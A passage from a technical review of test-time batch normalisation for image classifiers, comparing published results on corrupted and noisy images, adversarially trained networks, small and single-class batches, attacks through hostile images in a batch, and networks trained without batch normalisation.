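Test-time normalisation can correct the scale of the activations, but Gaussian noise also adds a different random amount to each one, which rescaling cannot remove. The accuracy it restores therefore roughly measures how much of the lost accuracy was due to the wrong scale.

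Nado and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With stored statistics, corrupted images produced many activations outside the range from training. Recomputing the statistics on the corrupted images brought most activations back into that range. However, the covariance between channels (how they vary together) still differed from that on training images. This is a limit of the method, which adjusts each channel separately.

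They also tested whether correcting a single layer is enough. When only the last batch normalisation layer used new statistics, the network did worse than with no correction. Errors from earlier layers had evidently changed the activations by then in ways that rescaling could not undo. In a network with only one batch normalisation layer, placed before the output, correcting that layer preserved most of the benefit. The first network therefore probably did worse because its earlier layers still used outdated statistics.

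### Results on standard networks

The correction consistently improves results on standard networks. The table compares results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities. Accuracy is in per cent, and a lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

| Study | Images per estimate | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, new | mCE, stored | mCE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
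| Schneider and colleagues | 50,000 | 39.2 | 50.7 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| Nado and colleagues | 100 | – | – | – | 60.3 |
| Benz and colleagues | 32 | 39.2 | 48.7 | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| Nandy and colleagues | – | 39.0 | 49.0 | 77.0 | 64.3 |

Nado and colleagues got the lowest error even though they used only 100 images at a time, so their ResNet-50 was probably somewhat better to begin with.

Test-time normalisation also helps other network designs. Benz and colleagues found improvements of 5 to 10 points for six networks on ImageNet-C and 5 to 11 points for eight networks on CIFAR-10-C. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 ready-made ImageNet networks and found that every design family improved, with mCE typically falling by about 10 points. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.5% for a ResNet-50 already trained for robustness with DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images.

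Test-time normalisation helps much less when a network has been trained on a far larger image collection. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and normalisation lowered its mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6. The same design trained on ImageNet alone improved from 66.6 to 56.7. Such large collections probably contain many blurred, noisy or badly lit pictures, so the stored statistics would already suit corrupted images fairly well.

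In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on clean images and lost 36.9 points on ImageNet-C. New normalisation statistics restored 11.5 of those points, or 31%. This does not fully support their conclusion that changes in means and variances can explain most of the accuracy lost to corruptions. Most of a standard network's loss must have another cause, or involve changes that one mean and one variance per channel cannot correct.

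### Corrected accuracy under Gaussian noise

Adversarially trained networks recover much more accuracy. The next table shows their accuracy, in per cent, after Nandy and colleagues recomputed the statistics on images with the same level of noise. These are the same networks that mostly failed with stored statistics. Each figure is again the mean of five runs, and two standard deviations are at most about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet.

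| Dataset | Training | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.0 | 40.1 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 81.6 | 74.2 | 62.4 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 64.9 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.4 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 60.8 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 33.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 47.3 | 39.8 |

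The tables in both papers give corrected ImageNet scores at σ = 0.5 of 44.9% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 47.3% for the ℓ2-trained network. The appendix of the workshop paper assigns these scores to the wrong networks.

On both datasets, the adversarially trained networks are more accurate at σ = 0.75 than the standard network is at σ = 0.25. They are still less accurate than a network trained on the same noise, which scores 60.9% on ImageNet at σ = 0.5.

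The recovered share puts these gains on a common scale. It is the accuracy that the correction restores, divided by the accuracy that the same network had lost to noise:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{corrected}-\text{uncorrected}}{\text{clean}-\text{uncorrected}}$$

At σ = 0.5, the ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 0.4%, a loss of 62.4 points. The correction restored 44.5 of those points, or 71% of the loss. The shares in the table below are calculated the same way from Nandy and colleagues' scores, in per cent.

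| Dataset | Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 35 | 13 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 81 | 70 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | 83 | 72 | 58 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 84 | 71 | 54 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 88 | 79 | 66 |

The share falls as the noise grows, and it falls much faster for the standard networks than for the adversarially trained ones. For the standard networks, it drops to less than a quarter of its starting value between σ = 0.25 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, and to about a tenth on ImageNet. For the adversarially trained networks, it stays at about two thirds of its starting value or higher.

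The correction changes no weights, so it helps separate two causes of failure. The adversarially trained networks had features that still worked in heavy noise, but the stored statistics prevented later layers from using them. In the standard networks, the noise had corrupted most of the features, and rescaling could not recover them.

The correction also largely explains why adversarial training seemed to help on CIFAR-10 and not on ImageNet. With new statistics, the ℓ∞-trained network leads the standard one by 40 points on CIFAR-10 and 37 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, and by 34 and 31 points at σ = 0.75. Adversarial training apparently produces a similar tolerance to strong noise on both datasets, but less of it shows on ImageNet when the networks use their stored statistics. At σ = 0.25 the leads still differ, at 34 and 22 points, mainly because the standard CIFAR-10 network has lost more of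 its clean accuracy than the standard ImageNet network.

The shares for CIFAR-10 are less certain than the corrected scores suggest. With stored statistics, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy at σ = 0.5 varied by almost eight points either way between runs, which puts the share anywhere from 66% to 73%. The two-point difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 is therefore too small to interpret. On ImageNet the spreads are tiny and the ℓ2-trained network's advantage is clear, but the comparison uses only one network of each kind. The runs varied the noise and image order, not the training.

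### Comparison with the half-space prediction

With test-time normalisation, the ℓ2-trained ImageNet network's accuracies are 53.7%, 47.3% and 39.8%, all above the half-space model's minimum of 35.4%. That minimum is the share of images that withstood attacks of radius 3. Nandy and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it suggests that the stored normalisation statistics caused most of the network's departure from the model.

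However, 35.4% is a lenient minimum, since it allows the network to misclassify every noisy copy of the remaining images. With a single flat boundary, noise is as likely to move an image away from the boundary as towards it, so an image that the network classifies correctly when clean should also be classified correctly in at least half of its noisy copies. The network was right on 59.8% of clean images, so 24.4% were classified correctly when clean but not under attack. Adding half of these, or 12.2 points, gives a stricter minimum of 47.6%.

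The corrected network exceeds this stricter minimum at σ = 0.25, roughly matches it at σ = 0.5 and falls about eight points below it at σ = 0.75. The shortfall does not rule out flat boundaries altogether, because an image close to several boundaries can be misclassified more than half the time. Each set of statistics also defines a slightly different classifier. The 35.4% figure comes from attacks on the network with its stored statistics, and the distances to the nearest errors may change when the statistics do.

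### Noise, blur, weather and digital faults

On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks are less accurate than standard ones under noise, but much more accurate with new normalisation statistics. The table gives percentage accuracies from the workshop paper by Nandy and colleagues, averaged over the corruptions in each group and their five severities. In the paper, the weather group includes reduced contrast.

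| Images | Standard, stored | Standard, new | ℓ∞, stored | ℓ∞, new | ℓ2, stored | ℓ2, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29.1 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 54.7 | 22.0 | 54.3 |
| Blur | 35.0 | 42.8 | 31.2 | 49.1 | 31.5 | 48.8 |
| Weather | 43.0 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 48.9 | 24.1 | 46.5 |
| Digital | 47.5 | 59.0 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.0 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 31.3 | 50.3 |
| Clean | 75.2 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 58.3 |

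With new normalisation statistics, the ℓ∞-trained network is only six percentage points less accurate under Gaussian noise than on clean images. New statistics also help under impulse noise, raising this network's accuracy from 14.6% to 53.7%.

After correction, the adversarially trained networks are also more accurate on blur, but less accurate on weather, digital corruptions and clean images. Their advantage across all 15 corruptions is small, at 2.7 points with ℓ∞ training and 1.3 with ℓ2 training, and it depends on how many kinds of noise and blur the benchmark includes. On a mix of clean batches and noisy ones like those in ImageNet-C, the corrected ℓ∞-trained network would be more accurate overall only if nearly half of the batches were noisy.

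Nandy and colleagues prefer relative mCE, which measures how much corruption raises a network's error above its error on clean images, compared with the same rise for AlexNet. The corrected ℓ∞-trained network scores 25.3 and the standard one 70.8. They argue that this comparison is fairer because adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images. It does show that these networks lose little accuracy under corruption, but it doesn't penalise their extra mistakes on clean images, which someone choosing a classifier would also have to accept.

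Replacing the stored statistics does not help with every corruption. It lowered the standard network's accuracy on defocus blur from 39.1% to 36.3%. On JPEG compression, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy barely changed (59.4% before, 59.2% after), presumably because its stored statistics already suited those images.

### Results from other adversarially trained networks

A second group, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), obtained similar results on ImageNet-C in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Test-time adaptation is the wider family of methods that adjust a model to the images it receives. They measured accuracy before and after recomputing the statistics on batches of 200 images, with no attack. For each benchmark, they compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones released by other groups. CIFAR-100-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a dataset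 like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The scores are averages over the 15 corruptions, apparently at the middle severity only.

| Benchmark | Standard, stored | Standard, new | Adversarially trained, stored | Adversarially trained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 39.8 | 52.2 | 30.7 and 31.0 | 53.5 and 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.9 | 86.5 | 79.5 and 79.1 | 84.9 and 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 56.4 | 68.8 | 52.5 and 50.6 | 57.1 and 54.3 |

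The ImageNet-C results closely match those of Nandy and colleagues. The adversarially trained networks are about nine points behind the standard one before adaptation and about one point ahead after it. Their advantage after adaptation grows with corruption severity, to roughly ten points at the highest level. One of the two adversarially trained networks came from Engstrom and colleagues, whose work was also the basis for the networks Nandy and colleagues tested. The other came from Salman and colleagues, so it is better evidence that the effect is not specific to one set of weights.

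On CIFAR-10-C, the standard network starts about four points behind the two adversarially trained networks, but recomputing the statistics puts it ahead of them by 1.6 and 3.3 points. The paper's text says that adversarially trained networks do better on CIFAR-10-C with test-time adaptation, but these scores for recomputed statistics alone show the opposite.

The CIFAR-10-C result is consistent with the large leads under strong Gaussian noise, because the benchmark's noise is mild and makes up only three of its 15 corruptions. A standard network keeps many useful features under such conditions, so its higher clean accuracy matters more. Wu and colleagues do not report the adversarially trained networks' scores for Gaussian noise alone, so their results support only the general pattern on ImageNet-C. The recovered shares of 70% to 79% at σ = 0.5 come from measurements by Nandy and colleagues.

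### The mixing weight

Both groups also varied the mixing weight ρ. Nandy and colleagues used ImageNet images with noise at σ = 0.5, in batches of 512, and Wu and colleagues used ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues' weight is the share given to the stored statistics, which is 1 − ρ. One sentence in their paper reverses this, but their formula and scores agree with the definition given here. The last column of the table is for the network from Salman and colleagues.

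| ρ | σ = 0.5, ℓ∞ | σ = 0.5, ℓ2 | ImageNet-C, standard | ImageNet-C, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 39.8 | 30.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 49.2 | 43.6 |
| 0.3 | 20.6 | 36.6 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| 0.5 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.9 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 |

The exact weight matters little once ρ reaches 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, both networks tested at σ = 0.5 achieve more than 90% of the gain they achieve with ρ = 1.

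Small weights are much less effective in heavy noise. At ρ = 0.1, the adversarially trained network in the last column has more than half of its full gain, but the ℓ∞-trained network at σ = 0.5 has only 4%. This is because, when noise makes a channel's standard deviation very large, mixing standard deviations leaves the normalised activations up to 1/ρ times too widely spread, which is ten times at ρ = 0.1 but only twice at ρ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues mix variances instead, which reduces these factors to about 3.2 and 1.4 and may also contribute to the difference between the two experiments.

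The ℓ2-trained network recovers at smaller values of ρ than the ℓ∞-trained one. At ρ = 0.3 it achieves 77% of its full gain, compared with 45% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Either noise shifts the ℓ2-trained network's activations less, or its later layers tolerate a larger remaining shift. We cannot tell which from the accuracies alone, but either would help explain why this network also does better with stored statistics.

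On ImageNet-C, the best weight ρ is below 1 for both networks, but the benefit is small. The standard network peaks at 53.3% with ρ = 0.4, about one point above its score with new statistics alone. The stored statistics probably still help because many of the corruptions are mild.

### Methods that change more than the statistics

Some methods recompute the statistics and then continue to train parts of the network on the test images. TENT (Wang et al., 2021) adjusts the learned scale and shift of each batch normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's predictions as correct labels and trains on them. Neither method needs true labels, but both can reinforce mistakes if the initial predictions are poor.

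Wu and colleagues report the accuracy of several such methods on standard networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C and a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics alone gave 52.2%, TENT gave 54.6% and a simple form of pseudo-labelling gave 56.6%. On CIFAR-10-C, the three were within about half a point of one another. Recomputing the statistics therefore provides most of the improvement on both benchmarks, and the further training adds at most a few points.

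On clean CIFAR-10 images, new normalisation statistics alone left the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks unchanged or lowered it by up to two points, while TENT raised it by 0.9 to 4.7 points. TENT took one network from 88.3% to 92.8%, close to the 94.8% of a standard network of similar design. Adversarial training may therefore reduce clean accuracy less than the usual scores suggest. But adjusting a network to clean images could weaken its resistance to attack, and the comparison does not include accuracy under PGD.

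Another approach prepares several sets of statistics in advance and chooses one for each image. In *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023) trained a small network to recognise the type of corruption from an image's frequency content. The method then takes the statistics for that type from a lookup table and averages them equally with the classifier's own stored statistics, so it needs only one image at test time.

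The small network identified the corruption correctly for only 66% of ImageNet-C images and 49% of CIFAR-10-C images. On ImageNet-C, it mostly confused similar types, such as two kinds of noise, whose statistics are nearly interchangeable. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh improved the accuracy of standard networks by about 8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4 on ImageNet-C. Under the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, a Wide-ResNet-28-10's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 72.9%. The method needs examples of every corruption in advance, which are easy to make for Gaussian noise by adding it to clean images.

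## When the correction fails or cannot be applied

Test-time normalisation works best on a large batch of images with the same noise and many different classes. It loses most of its benefit with batches of eight, and it can do far more harm than good when a batch contains only one class. A few adversarial images in a batch can also change the predictions for all the others. The reported gains in accuracy under attack come from a weak test. Networks without batch normalisation have no stored statistics to replace. Most of these measurements date from 2020 to 2024.

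### Small batches

Nandy and colleagues measured how batch size affects their two adversarially trained ImageNet networks at σ = 0.5, using only the test batch's statistics (ρ = 1). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images per batch | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| 32 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| 64 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| 128 | 43.3 | 45.4 |
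| 256 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| 512 | 44.8 | 47.2 |

With 64 images, both networks gain more than 90% of what they gain with 512. With eight, the ℓ∞-trained network gets a quarter of its 512-image gain and the ℓ2-trained network gets less than a fifth.

Standard networks seem to need batches of about the same size as the ℓ∞-trained network does. On ImageNet-C, Benz and colleagues used 32 images at a time and got 83% of the gain that Schneider and colleagues got with 50,000. The ℓ∞-trained network also gets 83% of its full gain from 32 images. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Nado and colleagues found only marginal improvements from batches larger than 100 images.

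Small batches do worse because pictures differ from one another. If half of a channel's variance comes from differences between pictures, the mean of eight pictures misses the true mean by about a quarter of the channel's standard deviation, while the mean of 512 misses it by about 3%. Such errors occur in every batch normalisation layer and change the input to the next.

Each image also contributes to the statistics used to normalise it. In a batch of eight, each image supplies an eighth of the mean, so subtracting the mean removes part of what distinguishes it from the others. With a single image, every normalised channel averages zero across the image, so that average no longer reflects how strongly a pattern appears.

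Giving the stored statistics some weight should help with small batches. But Nandy and colleagues varied the batch size only at ρ = 1, and varied ρ only with 512 images, so their results do not show how well this works in strong noise. A weight of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, since it halves the sampling error and reduces accuracy only slightly with a large batch.

The batch size limits only how accurately a system can estimate the statistics. Once the system has processed enough images with the same noise, it can keep the new statistics and classify later images one at a time.

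### Methods for single images

Some methods adapt to each image separately. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) adds a second task that needs no labels, and briefly trains the network on that task with each test image before classifying the image. The main experiments use group normalisation, because batch normalisation is ineffective with one image per batch. The standard version still worked well with batch normalisation when the stored statistics stayed fixed, but the online version, which carries its training over from one image to the next, did not.

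Another option is to prepare statistics for each corruption in advance, as Rezaei and Norouzzadeh did with their lookup table. On ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise, the table raised a standard ResNet-50's average accuracy from 28.8% to 35.8%. In Nandy and colleagues' experiments, recomputing the statistics on whole batches raised it from 29.1% to 40.2%. The lookup table gave about 60% of that gain while needing only one image at test time.

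Part of the shortfall probably comes from averaging the prepared statistics equally with the stored ones. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh did this because they had computed the prepared statistics from few images. On clean images, the method lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and by up to 1.4 points on ImageNet.

Wu and colleagues note that single-image methods usually do worse than batch methods. But single-image methods predict each image independently, which avoids the problems with unbalanced and hostile batches.

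### Batches with few classes

Nandy and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test set, so a batch of 512 images contained about 400 different classes. A motorway camera or a scanner in a specialist clinic would produce much less variety. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case, in which every image in the batch belongs to one class, using a standard ResNet-26 and CIFAR-10 batches of 500 images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the differences they reported. The last column is for their own method, which replaces the statistics of only some channels.

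| Images | Stored statistics | New statistics | New statistics in selected channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.0 | 19.9 | 87.0 |
| Severity 1 | 89.2 | 19.0 | 80.0 |
| Severity 2 | 83.9 | 18.4 | 76.5 |
| Severity 3 | 78.5 | 18.0 | 73.4 |
| Severity 4 | 71.2 | 17.5 | 69.5 |
| Severity 5 | 59.2 | 17.0 | 63.0 |

When a batch contained only one class, ordinary test-time normalisation reduced accuracy to between 17% and 20% at every severity, including on clean images, which was a far larger drop than the corruption caused.

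Test-time normalisation can remove class information when a batch contains only one class, because late layers contain channels that respond mainly to one class. Suppose a channel averages 3 on pictures of cats and 0 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. In a balanced batch of ten classes, its mean is 0.3 and its standard deviation about 1.03, so after normalisation it averages 2.6 on cats and −0.3 on other pictures. In a batch of only cats, its mean is 3, so normalisation shifts its average on cats to 0 and removes the signal that identified them.

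This also explains why the most common class in the batch suffers most. Vianna and colleagues found that accuracy on rare or absent classes fell less and sometimes rose slightly. They point out that well-trained networks place different classes in nearly perpendicular directions in their last layers. If cats are the most common class, subtracting their mean therefore moves them towards the decision boundary but hardly affects the other classes.

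Early layers separate the classes much less than later ones, so correcting them is safer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Vianna and colleagues corrected only the first 8 to 15 of roughly 30 layers. This worked much better than no correction when batches were balanced, and when they were unbalanced it worked much better than correcting every layer and often better than no correction.

Their method extends this idea to individual channels. Before deployment, they pass training images of one class at a time through the network and record how far each channel's statistics move from the stored ones. At test time, the channels that moved most keep their stored statistics. The share of channels that keep them grows from none in the first batch normalisation layer to all in the last. A second pass repeats the selection, using the first pass's predictions to estimate which classes are present.

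Selecting channels avoids most of the damage, but on single-class batches the method beats the stored statistics only at severity 5. The average gain there is 3.8 points with a spread of 22 points, so it is not dependable in any one case. The method also takes about twice as long as ordinary test-time normalisation.

Vianna and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, but one result from Wu and colleagues suggests that correcting mainly the early layers could work for these networks too. On ImageNet-C at the middle severity, both standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost only about two points when the last 16 batch normalisation layers kept their stored statistics. In the other layers, the test statistics had a weight of 0.4. The late layers may need more correction in stronger noise, since errors grow with depth.

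### Mixed and changing noise

A batch may also contain images with different amounts of noise. Suppose half the images are clean, with a variance of 1 in some channel, and noise raises the variance to 4 in the other half. The batch variance is then 2.5. Normalising with it makes the spread of the clean activations 37% too narrow and leaves that of the noisy activations 26% too wide, compared with 100% too wide under the stored statistics.

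The noisy half should lose little accuracy. In this example, it is normalised with the same statistics as a wholly noisy batch would be with a mixing weight of 0.5 on the variances, and Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost only 0.2 points on ImageNet-C at that weight. The clean half is at greater risk, because if noise makes a channel's standard deviation ten times larger, the clean activations end up at about a seventh of their proper scale.

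Nado and colleagues combined up to 19 types of corruption, at several severities, in the same test. With batches of 500 images, new statistics still gave better calibration than stored ones, meaning that the network's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but the benefit was smaller than with one corruption at a time. Better calibration does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and the average could hide losses on the most mildly corrupted images.

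When the noise changes over time, the correction lags behind. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh gave standard networks a stream of 16-image batches, each with a single corruption, and switched to another corruption after a fixed number of batches. At each step, they recomputed the statistics from the previous ten batches, so the old corruption continued to influence the statistics for ten batches after a switch.

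Their lookup table did better than this running update in almost every test. The running update did better only when the corruption stayed the same for 32 batches, or 512 images, and then only with a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and with a VGG-19 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A shorter window would react faster but give less reliable estimates. Statistics left over from a different corruption can also be worse than the original ones. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh found that statistics computed for one corruption often reduced accuracy considerably on dissimilar corruptions.

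When users add the noise themselves, as they do to certify predictions, they know its level and can prepare matching statistics in advance.

### Hostile images in the batch

Test-time normalisation could let an attacker change the prediction for an image without altering that image, which is impossible with stored statistics, because every image in a batch affects the mean and variance that the network applies to the rest. Suppose 5% of the images in a batch produce activations ten standard deviations above a channel's mean. They move the mean by half a standard deviation and make the standard deviation 2.4 times as large, so normalisation shrinks the other images' activations to about 40% of their proper spread.

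Wu and colleagues measured how much harm this can do. They altered a few images in each batch of 200, either to make the network give one chosen image a particular wrong label or to cause as many errors as possible on the unaltered images. The table gives their results, in per cent, for standard networks with recomputed statistics. For the second aim, they altered 20% of the images on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and 10% on ImageNet-C.

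| Benchmark | Wrong label achieved, 5% hostile | Wrong label achieved, 10% hostile | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 25.9 | 55.5 | 10.7 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 93.7 | 34.5 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 99.5 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 79.0 |

On ImageNet-C, ten hostile images in a batch of 200 almost always made the network mislabel the chosen image. The attacker knew the network's weights and could see the other images in the batch. In a smaller test on Gaussian noise, ten hostile images succeeded every time, whether or not the attacker could see the other images. With five, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials when the attacker could see them and 64% when the attacker could not.

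Adversarially trained networks are harder to attack in this way. With eight hostile images, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80 percentage points lower than for a standard network. But with 32 hostile images, 16% of the batch, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues let the attacker alter the hostile images by any amount in these tests, while adversarial training prepares a network only for small changes.

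Giving the stored statistics more weight also helps. With ρ = 0.4 and 20 hostile images, the attack's success rate against adversarially trained networks fell to about 20%, and accuracy on ImageNet-C without an attack hardly changed. This compromise would probably reduce accuracy more in strong noise, where low values of ρ restore much less of it.

As a remedy, Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *MedBN* (2024), replace each channel's mean with its median. They prove that attackers who control a single value can shift the mean without limit, but must control at least half of the batch to push the median outside the range of the unmanipulated values. The next table shows the effect on standard networks, in per cent, with the same shares of hostile images as in the error tests above.

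| Benchmark | Wrong label achieved, mean | Wrong label achieved, median | Error rate attacked, mean | Error rate attacked, median | Error rate unattacked, mean | Error rate unattacked, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 22.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8 | 2.8 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8 | 0.4 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

On ImageNet-C, using medians instead of means removed almost all of the attack's effect, but made performance about three points worse when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack still raised the error rate by seven points with medians, compared with 16 with means. The attacker knew about the defence in these tests, which makes the results more convincing.

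The theorem covers only the median. Park and colleagues still measure the spread by averaging the squared distances from the median, and hostile images can inflate that average. A version that also used a median for the spread defended the network well but substantially reduced its accuracy. The defence also weakens as the number of hostile images grows. With 80 in a batch of 200, the attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38% of the time.

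Even with the median or a lower mixing weight, the prediction for each image still depends on the other images in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a newer attack that uses the shared mean and variance to steer predictions only for images that contain a particular trigger. When the noise is steady, it is safer to compute the statistics once on trusted images and keep them fixed. Nado and colleagues successfully reused statistics from a first batch, which suggests that this would reduce accuracy only slightly.

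### Accuracy under attack

Nandy and colleagues also report that test-time normalisation makes adversarially trained networks more accurate on test images that an attacker has altered. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 34.2% to 41.1%, and the ℓ2-trained network's from 35.4% to 37.0%. These gains are doubtful because the corrected networks faced a weaker attack than the uncorrected ones.

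Nandy and colleagues used ordinary PGD on the uncorrected networks. With test-time normalisation, the network changes whenever the batch changes, so they attacked a set of substitutes. They made ten copies of the network and adapted each to a batch of 500 images with small random changes, no larger than the attack radius. The attack then looked for a change δ that maximises

$$-\log\left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i(y\mid x+\delta)\right]$$

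where pᵢ is the probability that copy i assigns to the correct class y. Averaging over copies in this way, known as expectation over transformation, is a standard method for attacking a defence that behaves randomly.

Averaging over ten copies did not make the attack noticeably stronger, because the copies were too alike. A random change spread evenly between −4/255 and 4/255 has a standard deviation of only 0.009, which barely affects a layer's statistics. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that the copies gave almost the same gradients. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 41.5% when they attacked with one copy, 41.4% with five and 41.1% with ten.

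A bigger weakness is that none of the copies was the network that finally classified the images. That network computed its statistics from the attacked images, whose coordinated changes can shift the activations much more than random ones. The attack did not account for this shift, so some of the seven-point gain may exist only because changes designed for one network work less well on a slightly different one.

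*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* reports even larger gains from using the batch's own statistics. Under PGD, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 46.6% for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and from 4.4% to 19.0% for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The same doubt may apply to these gains.

Re-tests of similar defences are good reason for caution. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine methods that adjust either the image or the network at test time. All nine were less robust than their original papers had reported. Five started from an already robust network, and none of those five improved on it.

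The nine methods did not include the one from Nandy and colleagues, but one of them also used other images in the batch. That one changes each image before classification to undo a possible attack. Its original evaluation used attacks designed for the network without the defence, and found 63.8% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues attacked the full method, accuracy fell to 58.4%, slightly below the network's 59.4% without the defence. The original evaluation had overstated accuracy by more than five points, which is not much less than the gain that Nandy and colleagues report for their method.

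*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) examined defences that update the model on test data. According to Wu and colleagues, that study and one by Croce and colleagues showed that such defences improve robustness only slightly.

Croce and colleagues recommend testing defences of this kind with attacks that work on the unmodified network, attacks that need only the network's outputs, and attacks that follow gradients through the whole defence. The last of these is practical for test-time normalisation because a batch's mean and variance are smooth functions of its images. Wu and colleagues have already used such gradients to construct their hostile images. Attacking Nandy and colleagues' networks this way would give a fairer comparison with the uncorrected accuracy.

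The result also depends on how many images the attacker controls. A single attacked image in a batch of 500 contributes 0.2% of each mean, so perturbing it barely changes the normalisation statistics. Ordinary PGD should then work about as well as it does without the correction.

### Robust networks without batch normalisation

Removing batch normalisation before training avoids the mismatch in stored statistics, but it also rules out test-time normalisation. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* describes NoFrost, which removes all normalisation layers and trains the network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The table compares ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with accuracy in per cent and an attack radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, is run in a fast version.

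| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with batch normalisation | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean and attacked images, with batch normalisation | 59.3 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| NoFrost, without normalisation | 74.1 | 22.5 | 9.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives 23.56% for NoFrost under PGD, but its table has 22.45%.)

The largest benefit is on clean images, where NoFrost scores almost 15 points more than the matching network with batch normalisation. Its advantage under attack shrinks from about nine points with PGD to three with AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone overstates the advantage. The paper attributes the improvement to avoiding the problem Xie and Yuille found with normalising clean and attacked images together.

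NoFrost keeps activations stable by standardising the weights instead. During training, it shifts each filter's weights so that they add up to zero and rescales them to a fixed spread. This could reduce the shift in the mean that noise causes, but the wider spread of the activations remains because there is no normalisation layer to divide it out.

The NoFrost networks may also tolerate such shifts better. In a test of ResNet-26 networks, the average gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most likely wrong class was 0.47 for NoFrost and 0.32 for the matching network with batch normalisation. With a larger gap, the probabilities can change more before the prediction does. But the test used clean pictures from only ten classes, so it is indirect evidence about noise.

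The paper's ImageNet-C results leave unclear how removing batch normalisation by itself affects accuracy under Gaussian noise. They average over all 15 corruptions and come from an extended version of NoFrost, which also trains on images altered in other ways. With a ResNet-50, this version scored about three points below a network trained with DeepAugment alone.

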